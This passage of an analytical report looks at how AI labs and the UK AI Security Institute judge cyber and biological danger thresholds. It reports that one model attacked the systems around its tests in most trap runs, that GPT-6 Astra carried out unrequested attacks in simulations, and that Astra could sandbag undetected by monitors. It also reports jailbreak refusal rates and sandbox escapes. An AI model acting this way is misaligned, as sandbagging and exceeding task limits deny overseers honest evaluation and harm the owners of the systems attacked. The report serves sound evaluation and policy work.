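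The directors also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. UK AISI tests safeguards, so it is well placed to make this claim, but a lack of reliable evidence doesn't show that the techniques will fail. Inc. Russia reports that UK AISI doesn't know when or by how much progress will accelerate, and that shortages of computing power and training data, or models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow it.

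Burnham repeated the words "highly uncertain" to MPs, but Downing Street left them out of its press release and quoted him as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Companies make narrower judgements when they decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

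- find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and develop working attacks on them, in many well-protected critical systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of complete attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

Neither condition mentions human experts. A model could beat professionals on every task in UK AISI's narrow suite and still fall short of Critical.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the known flaws in ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked, so it built a private set from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

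This is strong evidence about a few products, but OpenAI had to generalise from them to "many" critical systems. It was reasonable to err towards applying the designation, because it triggers stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's account cites no government test, although LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that UK AISI tested Astra before its release. The Zero Energy result, published three months later, supports the second condition, though nobody was defending the network. Irregular's finding that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets is evidence against that condition.

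Whether Astra was safe to release is a separate question, which depends on the safeguards that UK AISI had switched off for Zero Energy. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts, so the refusal rate alone can't show that the release was safe or unsafe.

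Some harm doesn't require a human attacker. OpenAI set traps to see whether models would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But UK AISI's September study recorded Astra carrying out unrequested attacks in simulations, so OpenAI's result for Astra doesn't hold in every setting.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

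Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's first chemical and biological threshold but not its second. The first concerns significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of weapon. The second concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage.

UK AISI's findings on protocols and troubleshooting make the first judgement plausible, but they come from unnamed models released by October 2025. The findings have little bearing on the second judgement, because outscoring a PhD holder on established procedures is poor evidence that a model can invent something new.

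UK AISI has recently had less access to Anthropic's models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had bypassed the institute for the first time. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that there was a second case within a month.

A verdict of "not reached" also requires more trust in the testing than "reached", because poor elicitation or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) can hide a skill. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could sandbag undetected by the monitors.

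Each company currently decides what counts as too dangerous and whether its own model qualifies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists defining harms and acceptable risks as the first gap in British policy, and the lack of legal powers to obtain models as the second.

### Early warning or exaggerated danger?

The best argument for expert baselines is that they give people time to prepare. In cyber security, people had about a year and a half to improve their defences between the first success on one of UK AISI's expert tasks and the surge in real attacks that Burnham reported.

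Sceptics reply that a lack of knowledge is seldom what stops attackers, especially in biology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and university-trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. The case shows that educated people and a budget aren't enough, but it only partly supports the sceptics, because some of the failures came from scientific mistakes that a better adviser might have caught.

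Models passed UK AISI's biology baseline in 2024, but biological attacks are too rare for the years since to show whether AI has raised the risk of one. If an attack happened on average once every 20 years without AI, and AI doubled that rate, the chance of two years without an attack would fall only from 90% to 82%.

The sceptics' argument is no reason to find a low score reassuring either. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, based on interviews with dozens of specialists, concludes that evaluations are useful for exploring what models can do but can't establish that the models are safe in real-world conditions.

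How much a false alarm matters depends on what people do in response. The basic precautions that the National Cyber Security Centre recommends would be worth taking even if the models turned out less dangerous than they seem. Blocking risky biology questions would do more harm, because vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions. It therefore makes sense to act on a cyber baseline fairly quickly, but to ask for evidence of uplift before imposing broad restrictions on biology.
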